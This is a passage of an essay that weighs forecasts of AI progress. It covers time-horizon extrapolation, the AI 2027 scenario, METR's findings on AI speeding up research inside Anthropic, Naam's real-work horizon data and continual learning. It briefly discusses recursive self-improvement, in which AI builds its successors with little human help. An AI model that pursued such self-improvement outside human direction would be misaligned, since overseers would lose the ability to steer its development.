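The necessity reading, on which general capability requires this skill but may also require others, supports a much weaker forecast. A system may become general some time after it learns to split unfamiliar problems, because it may still lack memory, judgment or the ability to keep working toward a goal.

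If the sufficiency reading is right, a system that splits problems well and has enough solved parts should be able to do long, open-ended work. By late 2026, leading models had solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the agents in Kirgis's experiment could do all the engineering that research required. Supporters of this reading therefore have to explain the two rejected papers. They could say that the agents lacked one more part, the ability to judge when a result is good enough, but that reply would be fair only if they named the missing part before the next experiment.

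### Where forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, extrapolates time horizons together with the speed-up that AI gives to coding. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems could complete months-long software tasks by late 2026 and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027, according to Naam. The group has since revised its forecasts. Extrapolating a horizon doesn't require a theory of which skills lengthen it. The method works as long as those skills keep improving together, but overshoots if one that matters for real projects falls behind.

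In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places this acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with little human help, less than a year away.

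The evidence for the 80% is hard to assess because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. People still chose and divided the problems, so AI can speed up AI research without being able to plan a research programme. A forecast of fast progress over the next year therefore doesn't depend on the sufficiency reading. A forecast that AI research will go on without people would hold only if agents can divide up the research and keep revising the plan, whatever skills that takes.

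Naam disputes the fast forecasts with data from real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and of about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The lengths aren't strictly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for a full tenfold difference, the extrapolated horizons would be three to four times as long.

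A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or about 15 months at the rate since 2024. If horizons on real work are growing as fast as METR's, Naam's figures push back the dates in the fast forecasts but don't refute them. A stronger objection to those forecasts is his claim that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than they predict. The claim covers a short period at one company, but slower growth on real work is what we would expect if benchmark tasks leave out a skill that real projects need.

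Other forecasters expect the missing skill to be continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Chollet, argued in 2025 that its absence would hold AI back for years. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that fits his view. Leading models could write down lessons from a complex board game, yet they didn't improve even after 30 attempts. METR's tasks probably wouldn't expose this weakness, because they are self-contained and the people whose completion times serve as the baseline also started with no background. A model's time horizon could keep doubling without showing whether the model could learn a job over several months.
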